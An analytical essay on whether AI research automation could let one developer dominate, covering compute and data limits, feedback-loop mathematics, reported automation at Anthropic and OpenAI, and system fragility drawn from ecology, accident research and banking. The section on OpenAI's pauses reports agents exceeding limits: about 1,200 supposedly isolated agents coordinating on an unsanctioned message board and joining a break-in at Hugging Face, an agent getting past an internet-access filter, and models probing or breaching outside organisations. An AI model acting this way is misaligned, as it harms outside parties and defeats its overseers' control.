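Constantin's panel finds that new, high-quality data are running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It also notes that AI investment has exceeded that of earlier booms, but the benefits don't yet appear in national economic statistics or companies' returns. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of the US stock market's gains in 2025, so a loss of confidence in AI would also hurt many of the investors who fund it.

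This is good evidence that the method of the past five years is getting harder to continue, but it is not a forecast that AI will level off. The panel also calls the recent pace unprecedented and, according to Smith, says that if it continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. A turn to reasoning doesn't remove the need for compute either. A model that thinks ten times as long about each question needs about ten times as much computing to answer it, and the total grows with every user.

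### How far better algorithms can replace compute

The main reply to these concerns is that developers keep getting more from the same chips. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute, or a better one with the same compute. Estimates of the rate differ widely. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Goldstein and Salib cite a halving of costs every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold a year.

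Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

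If compute stopped growing, efficiency gains of 3.5-fold a year would be worth a tenfold increase in compute after 22 months, while gains of 1.9-fold a year would take 44 months. The lower rate may not apply to frontier models, because Patel and Han used tiny training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations and left out the later training that teaches reasoning. Their experiment also covers only published methods, and the leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

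These gains also depend on the inputs they are supposed to replace. In the equation for algorithmic progress above, freezing experimental compute slows the search for better methods. If β is 1, for example, A then rises by a fixed amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. And if better data have produced most of the gains in pretraining, a shortage of good data would slow efficiency gains as well as scaling. The shortage would do less harm if the gains came mainly from cleaning and selecting text that developers already had. Patel and Han compared whole collections that differed both in how broadly they covered the web and in how carefully they were filtered, so their main result can't separate the two effects.

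Efficiency is therefore a strong reason to expect progress to continue if spending slows, though it is only weak evidence that the pace would stay the same.

### Catching up, or dropping out

A slowdown would help followers if it affected the leader first. This could happen because the largest developer needs the projects that take longest to build. On Epoch AI's estimates, a leader expanding from $30 billion of compute to $300 billion may have to wait four or five years for a new chip factory. A follower expanding from $3 billion to $30 billion waits only two or three years for a large data centre and its power supply. If the leader added little in the meantime and the follower could still buy chips, the follower would reach the leader's present scale before the leader's next expansion was ready.

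A financial limit might instead favor the leading developer. If investors lose confidence in AI generally, they may abandon the weaker developers first and leave the leader with most of the remaining money.

Even if the slowdown would eventually favour followers, they must survive until it comes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and, according to the essay, three of them have had little success. Ho thinks OpenAI and Anthropic lose money because they must keep spending more to stay ahead of cheaper competitors such as Qwen and Kimi. A general slowdown could therefore make the leaders profitable but also give those competitors a chance to catch up.

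Whether other companies can catch up therefore depends partly on when costs stop rising. If costs stopped rising now, several companies could afford to continue and might catch up within a few years. After two more tenfold increases, a frontier model would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that had dropped out would have to raise that much before it could benefit from the leader's slower growth.

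## Whether AI research by AI lets a leader pull away

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower growth in compute will slow progress, but their forecast leaves out the possibility that AIs take over much of the research. Forethought describes the hypothesis that a runaway feedback loop would start once AI systems could handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. A single developer would gain the most if the loop were strong and its results stayed within the company.

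### The feedback loop in numbers

Let A be software quality, meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let S be all the research effort so far. A common assumption is

A = S^r,

with both quantities starting at 1. The exponent r, called the return to research, sets how much the software improves each time total effort doubles. Suppose that AIs do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so effort per month rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before, but twice as much AI labour is available to supply it. Each doubling therefore takes

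2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes four months and r is 1, every later doubling also takes four months, so growth is exponential and ten doublings take 40 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and ten take 25 months. Any number of doublings fits into 37 months, so growth is hyperbolic. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and ten take about eight years. The software keeps improving, but ever more slowly. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor, k has the same threshold of 1.

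In practice, AI systems that build better AI systems cannot keep doubling their capability in ever shorter times. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that building each new generation takes time, which he calls the generation time. If it always takes at least three months, capability stays finite at every date, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential if the improvements get larger, for example from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold. Ord expects such a period to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

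Other limits could take effect sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI research by AI could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but adds that frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, so the whole curve looks like an S. The researchers don't know when those frictions would take hold, and they can't rule out that progress keeps accelerating for years. The curve might therefore flatten only after AI had far surpassed people.

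### Estimates of the return to research

In steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough calibration of r at about 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. The studies it reviews disagree about how fast efficiency has grown. One finds 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones, while another finds tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples annually, those figures imply values of r of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1.

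*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites higher estimates of r. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

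The speed of an explosion varies a lot within that range. In the simple loop above, with a first doubling of four months, progress becomes ten times faster after 33 months if r is 1.2 and after 13 months if r is 1.9. The historical data also come from research done mostly by people. Chan and colleagues note that other fields have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, and that many researchers working at once may duplicate each other's work.

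### When experiments are the scarce input

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Suppose research effort is

effort = A^a · E^(1−a),

where E is the compute available for experiments and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of research labour. If E is fixed, doubling A no longer doubles the effort, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up only if a · r is greater than 1. With r at 1.2 and labour and experiments weighted equally, each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before. Labour would need a weight of more than 0.83 for the loop to accelerate. With r at 1.9, a weight of 0.53 would be enough.

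Labour's weight could also change as AI labour becomes abundant. If clever analysis can easily replace experiments, the weight rises towards 1 and scarce compute barely slows the loop. If each idea needs a fixed amount of testing, the weight falls towards zero and the supply of experiments limits the loop's speed.

Nobody has measured well how far labour can replace experimental compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues read the same work as showing that, if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software alone cannot drive an explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and more research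 could improve those extrapolations.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Early employees at Anthropic wrote their code by hand, and later ones took short snippets from chatbots, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude does at least large parts of the work under close direction in more than 90 percent of cases, but it doesn't work fully autonomously in any category that Anthropic measured. Anthropic reported all these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

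If Claude did its 26 percent share of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90 percent the limit would be ten times as fast, and at 95 percent, twenty times. This pattern, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, explains why the last human tasks matter most. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that Claude's sessions are waiting for a person around 80 percent of the time. But the calculation understates Claude's present contribution, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

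Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", so by its own account it had not yet done so. METR, an outside organization, estimates that capability gains at Anthropic have nearly doubled in speed, but its estimate doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI systems doing research.

OpenAI's figures mostly show how heavily its staff use AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures are also self-reported, and they measure effort rather than progress. Researchers who each ran ten agents and discarded nine of the results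 would raise both. The success rates described earlier come closer to measuring output.

AI models looked less capable in a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, with each further 1 percent taking an estimated 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each for computing and other costs to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for an improvement of about 4 percent, though METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

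Diminishing returns may explain such results. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an orchard robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robot makes the first hour's harvest much faster, but people must still climb for the rest. A better robot reaches higher, so AI's contribution depends on how much each new model extends that reach.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

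Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress could already speed itself up without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: r, the returns to research effort; the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index; and the number of index points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. With r at 1 and the third quantity at 6.5, each index point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

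They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

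The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on tasks that people do overstates the gain for research as a whole. But r may also be higher than 1. If it is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8 percent and the same 9 percent exceeds it. The economists also think the gain per point has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

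Ramez Naam finds a much larger shortfall in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, so even fully autonomous AI research need not cause an explosion. In his view, ideas get harder to find, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects very fast progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

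Most of the gap between these estimates could come from how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much less than Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over the same 16 index points, those gains would leave the loop about four to seven times too weak, which is close to Naam's range. But his essay appeared in September, before METR published its evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. That evidence makes his claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration harder to maintain for that company, although a single doubling in speed does not amount to runaway acceleration.

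Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They argue that once AIs match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Even if progress didn't speed up, efficiency gains at the present rate would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, growth that took the US research workforce seven decades.

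That comparison shows how much thinking would be available, but not how much of it would be useful. For example, if AI improved only one of two equally costly training steps, total efficiency could at most double, even if that step became free. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until a step that AI can't improve limits it. Spurts may also be limited to fields where a computer can check the results, so a developer could pull far ahead in software and mathematics but remain close to its rivals elsewhere.

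### When several developers run the loop at once

Developers expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" (quoted in Pistillo et al.). Ord also thinks AI research by AI would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all contest more likely. Leads widen under hyperbolic growth, as shown earlier, but that comparison put both developers on the same growth path, whereas in practice they would have different amounts of compute.

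Suppose two developers start with equally good software and share nothing, but the leader has twice the compute. Its first doubling takes four months and the follower's takes eight. After two years, the simple loop gives the following multiples of their starting software quality:

| Return to research | Leader | Follower with half the compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 21 | 6 | 3.4 |
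| r = 1.0 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| r = 1.2 | 590 | 11 | 55 |

More compute helps the leader in every row, even where the loop is too weak to sustain itself. A strong loop makes that advantage much larger.

Better software alone is a weaker advantage. In this model, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to compute · A^(1 − 1/r). If r is 1.2, a follower with software half as good needs only 12 percent more compute to improve at the same percentage rate as the leader. If r is 1.9, it needs 39 percent more. So a follower with plenty of chips could overtake a leader with better software if it acts before the leader's growth becomes too fast.

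The leader might use the extra revenue from better software to buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include such a loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for chips and data, and note that it can operate within a single company. But new data centres take years to build, so this loop is much slower than one that runs on software alone.

Leaked methods help the follower catch up. In the earlier illustration of diffusion, copying closed the log gap at a rate of 0.1 a month. If r is 1.2 and the leader's software doubles every four months, the loop widens a small gap at a rate of about 0.03 a month, so developers with equal compute would converge. At that r, the loop outpaces copying once the software doubles faster than about every five weeks. If r is 1.9, a doubling time of just over three months is enough. Rivals could therefore stay close through the early stages and then separate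 quickly, unless their AIs also made copying faster.

A leaked method also helps some followers more than others. Researchers have found that many improvements in algorithms mainly help large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which improving software beyond what a developer's compute can exploit brings no benefit. A leak would then help a rival with large data centres far more than a small laboratory. The same dependence on compute would hold back the leader, which would need more chips to benefit from better algorithms.

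Followers will be able to get the leader's older abilities cheaply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect today's cognitive work to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. Many companies could then automate research, but a leader could still be using much better AIs than its rivals could afford.

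Outsiders may never have seen those better AIs. Willison guesses that spending on agents at OpenAI jumped in late July because employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had used it for about a month before customers could. Secrecy doesn't by itself lengthen a lead, since followers also use unreleased models. If every developer releases its models two months after first using them, the gap between their public models is the same number of months as the gap between their private ones. But if the leader waits six months and a follower waits two, the leader is four months ahead internally when their public models are equally good. Rivals would also have fewer products to copy while the leader continued its research.

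A leader can lose ground by supervising its AIs more carefully. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the main research directions and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. As the other steps get faster, waiting for those decisions takes up a larger share of development time, and a follower that lets AIs make them could catch up. It would also run a greater risk that a faulty or disloyal AI corrupts later AIs, which could delay the follower by far more time than it had saved.

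Governments could change the competition more abruptly. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare ways to limit automated AI research, but warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. That company could then pull away even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI were too weak to sustain itself.

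## Whether large, tightly connected systems break down

A developer that used AI to speed up its own research would run more and more chips, agents and customers' work through one connected system. According to avturchin's essay on S-curves, larger systems behave more chaotically, which could hold a leader back even while its research was accelerating. Researchers in ecology, accident research and finance have developed more precise versions of this idea, each of which applies under its own conditions.

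### May's limit on random connections

Ecologists long believed that complexity made ecosystems more stable, as Dunne recounts in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. A predator with many kinds of prey, for example, can survive the loss of one. In 1970 Gardner and Ashby tested the general idea on a computer, using randomly linked systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. Their results suggested that such systems stay stable until the share of possible links that are present passes a critical level, and then suddenly become unstable. Two years later Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, worked out that level for large systems.

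In May's model, each of S parts would recover from a small disturbance at a rate of 1 if left alone. A share C of the possible links is present. Through each link, a disturbance in one part pushes another up or down at random, with typical strength σ. When S is large, the system almost certainly returns to normal if

σ · √(S · C) < 1,

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1. Roughly speaking, each part receives about S · C pushes. Because their directions are random they partly cancel, so their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable if that combined push is weaker than a part's own recovery.

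If a tenth of the possible links are present, σ must stay below 0.32 in a system of 100 parts and below 0.1 in a system of 1,000. But the larger system also has about 100 links per part, compared with about 10 in the smaller one. If every part kept 10 links, the limit on σ would stay at 0.32 even with a million parts. May's result therefore restricts how many strong connections each part can have. A developer could grow a great deal without approaching the limit if the parts it added interacted with only a few others.

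### Connections that are not random

The main objection to May's model is that neither nature nor engineers connect things at random. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, showed how much the type of link matters. Two linked parts are enough to see why:

dx/dt = −x + a · y,
dy/dt = −y + b · x.

This pair is stable if a · b is less than 1. If a and b are both 2, each part pushes the other up faster than either recovers, and a small disturbance grows. If a is 2 and b is −2, the links are just as strong, but a rise in x lowers y, which pulls x back down. The disturbance swings back and forth and dies out. Predators and prey have this second kind of link, since more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey.

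With σ at 0.5 and C at 0.1, a random system becomes unstable at about 40 parts. Allesina and Tang found that a system of predator-prey links stays stable up to about 304. If the two parts in each linked pair instead help each other or harm each other, the limit is about 15. More realistic structure didn't always make systems more stable. In one set of simulations, predator-prey systems had at least an even chance of stability up to 148 species, but only up to 75 when the links followed a standard model of food webs.

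Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming random links. He splits each pair of effects into a part that balances out and a part that doesn't. If a predator gains 5 from its prey and the prey loses 5, the effects are large but balance exactly, so they don't destabilise the system. The system is stable if the combined effect of the unbalanced parts is weaker than the slowest part's own recovery. Many small imbalances can together exceed that limit, but a large system can still be stable if its links are well balanced. His method also gives a minimum speed of recovery, which matters because a system that takes a month to recover from one disturbance may suffer another before it has finished.

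May suggested that dividing a system into blocks would help stabilize it. In his example, 12 species with 15 percent of the possible links are almost never stable, but the same number of links arranged within three separate groups of four gives a 35 percent chance of stability. *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (Grilli, Rogers and Allesina, 2016) found that this doesn't hold in general. In its analysis of two groups, concentrating links within the groups helped moderately if the groups were about equal in size and the average effect of one species on another was negative. In most other cases it made no difference or made the system less stable.

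Under these tests, a system is unstable if any part of it is, even if the damage stays within that part. Containing damage is the usual reason for dividing a ship into watertight compartments. In May's example, each group of four has about a 70 percent chance of being stable, so when one group fails, the other two will often survive.

*Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2023) identifies a class of networks that are guaranteed to be stable once they are large and varied enough, so the mathematics doesn't support a general law that large systems break down. It also offers little information about any particular AI developer, because nobody has measured a developer's links in these terms, and because May's criterion concerns small disturbances to a system at rest, whereas AI developers are growing quickly.

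### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied large accidents, starting with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal accidents*, Perrow (1999) identifies two dangerous properties of systems. The first is interactive complexity, which allows small failures in separate parts to combine in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that a process can't be paused, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and it has little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and he calls them "normal" for that reason, although they may be rare.

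One of his cases is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room. There it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine, and the crew couldn't see the one that had formed.

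Adding safeguards doesn't always help, because each one adds complexity. Perrow points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. But he also says that better organisation and technology made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The accidents he calls inevitable are therefore inevitable only while a system stays as it is, and its owners may be able to change it.

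Safety engineers are more optimistic. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies their methods to AI, describes how designers can identify dangerous states of a whole system and then either design them out or add controls that return the system to normal. This works only for states that the designers foresee, and Perrow's theory is about accidents that they don't foresee. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment must say which interactions are dangerous. These interactions differ a good deal between a training run, a company and an economy.

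### One failed chip in a training run

A conventional training run is tightly coupled. All the chips must combine their results after every batch of data, so the whole job stops if one fails. The developer then has to replace the chip, reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since.

If a system needs every one of its parts, its chance of failing in a given period is

1 − (1 − F₁) · (1 − F₂) · … · (1 − F_N),

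where each F is the chance that one part fails. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, uses this formula to show how a system can be far less reliable than its components. Suppose each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A job on 16,384 chips then has a 28 percent chance of a failure in any given hour, and a job on 131,072 chips has a 93 percent chance.

How much this matters depends on the time lost per failure, R. If failures happen only while the job is running, N chips do the work of

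N / (1 + N · R / 50,000)

perfectly reliable ones, with R in hours. The table shows the share of time spent on useful work:

| Chips | Time between failures | Useful time if each failure costs 10 minutes | Useful time if each failure costs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 95 percent | 99 percent |
| 131,072 | 23 minutes | 70 percent | 96 percent |
| 1,048,576 | 3 minutes | 22 percent | 74 percent |

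Failures limit how much work the run can do. If it loses ten minutes to each failure, it can never do the work of more than 300,000 reliable chips, however many the developer adds. Faster recovery raises this limit, which is 3 million chips if each failure takes one minute.

The failure rate in this example comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Faults in the chips and their memory caused roughly 59 percent of them, and the rest came from other hardware, software and the network. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so the average interruption, counting 47 planned stops, took up less than 17 minutes.

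A year later, Google had made its training system less tightly connected. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes hardware interruptions several times an hour. When a group of chips failed, the others continued at about 97 percent of full speed while it recovered, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Google's chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, which was not noticeably worse than Meta's result despite the more frequent failures.

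Developers can loosen the coupling further by letting groups of chips work separately for longer. In *DiLoCo* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight groups of chips that exchanged results 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and the models were just as good. If a group dropped out, the others could carry on. It is harder to show that this works equally well for the largest models.

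A chip that returns wrong numbers without stopping is harder to deal with, because the combining step passes its error to every other chip. Google's system repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps to check for suspected errors of this kind, and about 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault, or roughly one training step in 6,700. Without such checks, a larger run might spread errors rather than just stop more often.

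Hardware failures therefore make very large training runs more expensive, but so far they have not limited the size of those runs. In this case the fragility was easy to measure, and engineers had a strong financial reason to reduce it.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

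Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed the start of its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

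These events fit Perrow's idea of complex interactions well, but they fit his idea of tight coupling less well. The message board connected parts that the designers had treated as separate, as the leak between the tanker's cargo and its engine room did. But OpenAI could stop its work and resume it later, which the operators of a runaway chemical reaction can't do. OpenAI chose to stop the other training runs because the fault in one cast doubt on safeguards they shared, not because it physically disabled them.

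A single pause of this length has a small effect on the race. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that pauses for two weeks ends up about 8 percent less capable than it would have been, and a three-month lead shrinks to two and a half months. The loss from the August pause was smaller, because it covered only part of OpenAI's training. Repeated pauses would matter more. A leader that lost two weeks in every six months would use up a three-month lead in about three years if its followers never paused.

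The followers also stopped, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Developers that train similar agents in similar ways are likely to run into similar problems, and one company's accident can lead regulators or customers to demand precautions from all of them.

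A developer also has a reason to tolerate more risk if pausing would set it back. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies a concept from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. When an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety rule and nothing terrible happens, its members come to regard the breach as normal. A leading developer with a rival two weeks behind would find it especially hard to stop for two weeks. Close competition could remove the slack that made OpenAI's pauses possible, and make the company more tightly coupled than its technology requires.

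### Losses that spread between firms

Banks are the best-studied example of failures that spread between companies. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) compares financial networks to food webs and to the spread of disease. According to the paper, banks adopted increasingly complex financial instruments before the 2008 crisis because these appeared to offer each bank good returns at little risk, while almost nobody considered the effect on the whole system.

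Connections between banks can absorb a loss or spread it. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that dense connections make a network safer when shocks are small, but more fragile when shocks exceed a certain size.

Suppose a bank defaults on its debts, and ten other banks can each survive a loss of up to $2 billion. If the bank owed $11 billion split equally among all ten, each loses $1.1 billion and survives. If it owed the same sum to only five of them, each of those five loses $2.2 billion and fails. If it instead owed $30 billion split equally among all ten, each loses $3 billion and all ten fail. If it owed the $30 billion to only five, those five fail, but the other five survive if they have no links to the failed banks.

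The danger of dense connections therefore depends on the size of the shock relative to the reserves, which a map of the connections doesn't show. In lecture slides on banking, May favoured dividing the system into modules, which he compared to the 1933 American law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The example supports this approach for large shocks, but the division also leads to more failures from small ones.

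Individual banks have too little incentive to make the network safe. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a bank considers how its failure would affect its immediate creditors, but not the losses those creditors would pass on to others. AI developers may likewise sign contracts that are reasonable for them and their suppliers but leave the industry exposed.

The comparison with ecology has critics. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted rigorous statistical tests before anyone based policy on such simple models. He asked whether people would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The same caution applies to extending the models from banks to AI, where the arithmetic of losses and reserves still holds but the particular thresholds don't.

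### Suppliers, money and models that developers share

Nearly all frontier developers depend on TSMC, which makes both Nvidia's chips and the ones Google designs for its own AI. An earthquake or blockade that closed TSMC's factories would cut off new chips to competing developers at the same time. Having several developers therefore does little to protect against this kind of failure.

A halt that affects every developer doesn't necessarily help followers catch up. Suppose a leader has 200,000 chips, a follower has 100,000, and both were about to double their stock within a year. If deliveries stop for a year, the leader still has twice as many chips, and the follower reaches 200,000 after two years instead of one.

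Some suppliers invest in the AI developers that buy from them. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Growth at each company supports the others, and a decline at one hurts the others. Mutually reinforcing links of this kind made the ecological models least stable.

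For example, suppose developers cut their chip orders by $10 billion. For every dollar of lost sales, the supplier invests 50 cents less in developers, who then order 50 cents less. The cuts add up to

10 / (1 − 0.5) = $20 billion.

If the supplier invested 90 cents less for every dollar of sales it lost, the spending cuts would add up to $100 billion. Cash reserves and outside investors can interrupt this process, so its strength depends on how much of the developers' spending is funded by their own suppliers.

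Customers who rely on the same few models also risk being hit by the same fault at the same time. Suppose a thousand companies use a thousand different systems, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year. About ten companies will have a fault, and the rest can help them or take over their work. If all thousand use one model with the same 1 percent chance, the average is still ten affected companies a year, but in most years none are affected and occasionally all thousand are. Physics Today's *Biology provides insights into recent banking crisis* describes a similar weakness in the banks that Haldane and May studied, which were heavily connected and much alike.

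Easy switching between models reduces this risk only if the remaining suppliers have spare capacity. If three equal suppliers each use 80 percent of their chips and one fails, its customers would push the other two to 120 percent of capacity. They would have to turn customers away, or might fail themselves. With five suppliers, the remaining four would be at 100 percent, and with ten, the remaining nine would be at 89 percent. A more concentrated market therefore needs more idle capacity to survive the loss of one supplier, and idle chips are expensive.

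Manheim generalises this concern, proposing that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draft animals and could borrow from its neighbours, but a modern one may need satellites, specialised chips and software on distant servers. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are a counterexample, because engineers designed them to survive failures, but he notes that the engineers prepared for the failures they expected.

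Manheim's hypothesis depends on several assumptions, including that companies keep favouring efficiency over resilience and that weaknesses remain hard to find. AI could undermine the second assumption by finding weaknesses before they cause harm. It could also support the first if businesses dismiss the staff who could have taken over when a model failed. Manheim gives reasons to expect growing fragility but doesn't measure how fast it grows, so his hypothesis can't be used to predict whether collapse would come before or after one developer had pulled ahead.

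### Whether fragility would prevent dominance

Even if large systems are fragile, AI developers may not remain equal. A failure that stops only the leader shortens its lead by the time lost, while one that stops every developer leaves their relative strength about the same. A financial crash could even favour the leader, as noted earlier.

Fragility is a stronger objection to lasting dominance than to a brief lead. Suppose a leading developer has a 10 percent chance each year of a failure that ends its dominance. It has a 59 percent chance of staying dominant for five years, which may be long enough to disable its rivals, and about a half percent chance of staying dominant for fifty. But a dominant developer could use its position to make itself safer. If it reduced the annual risk to 1 percent, its chance of lasting fifty years would be about 61 percent.

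A dominant developer could reduce the risk by dividing itself into parts that can survive without each other. Ashby thought systems stay reliable for long periods because their parts are not fully joined, and Chadwick's *The Limits of the Plannable* (1977) suggested that this must also apply to attempts to plan and control a society and its economy. A developer that ran everything through one AI would have close control but no independent backup. If it gave separate AIs their own chips, power and authority to act, it would be harder to destroy, but those AIs would also be harder to keep in agreement. It could then face the coordination problems that copies of one AI might otherwise avoid.

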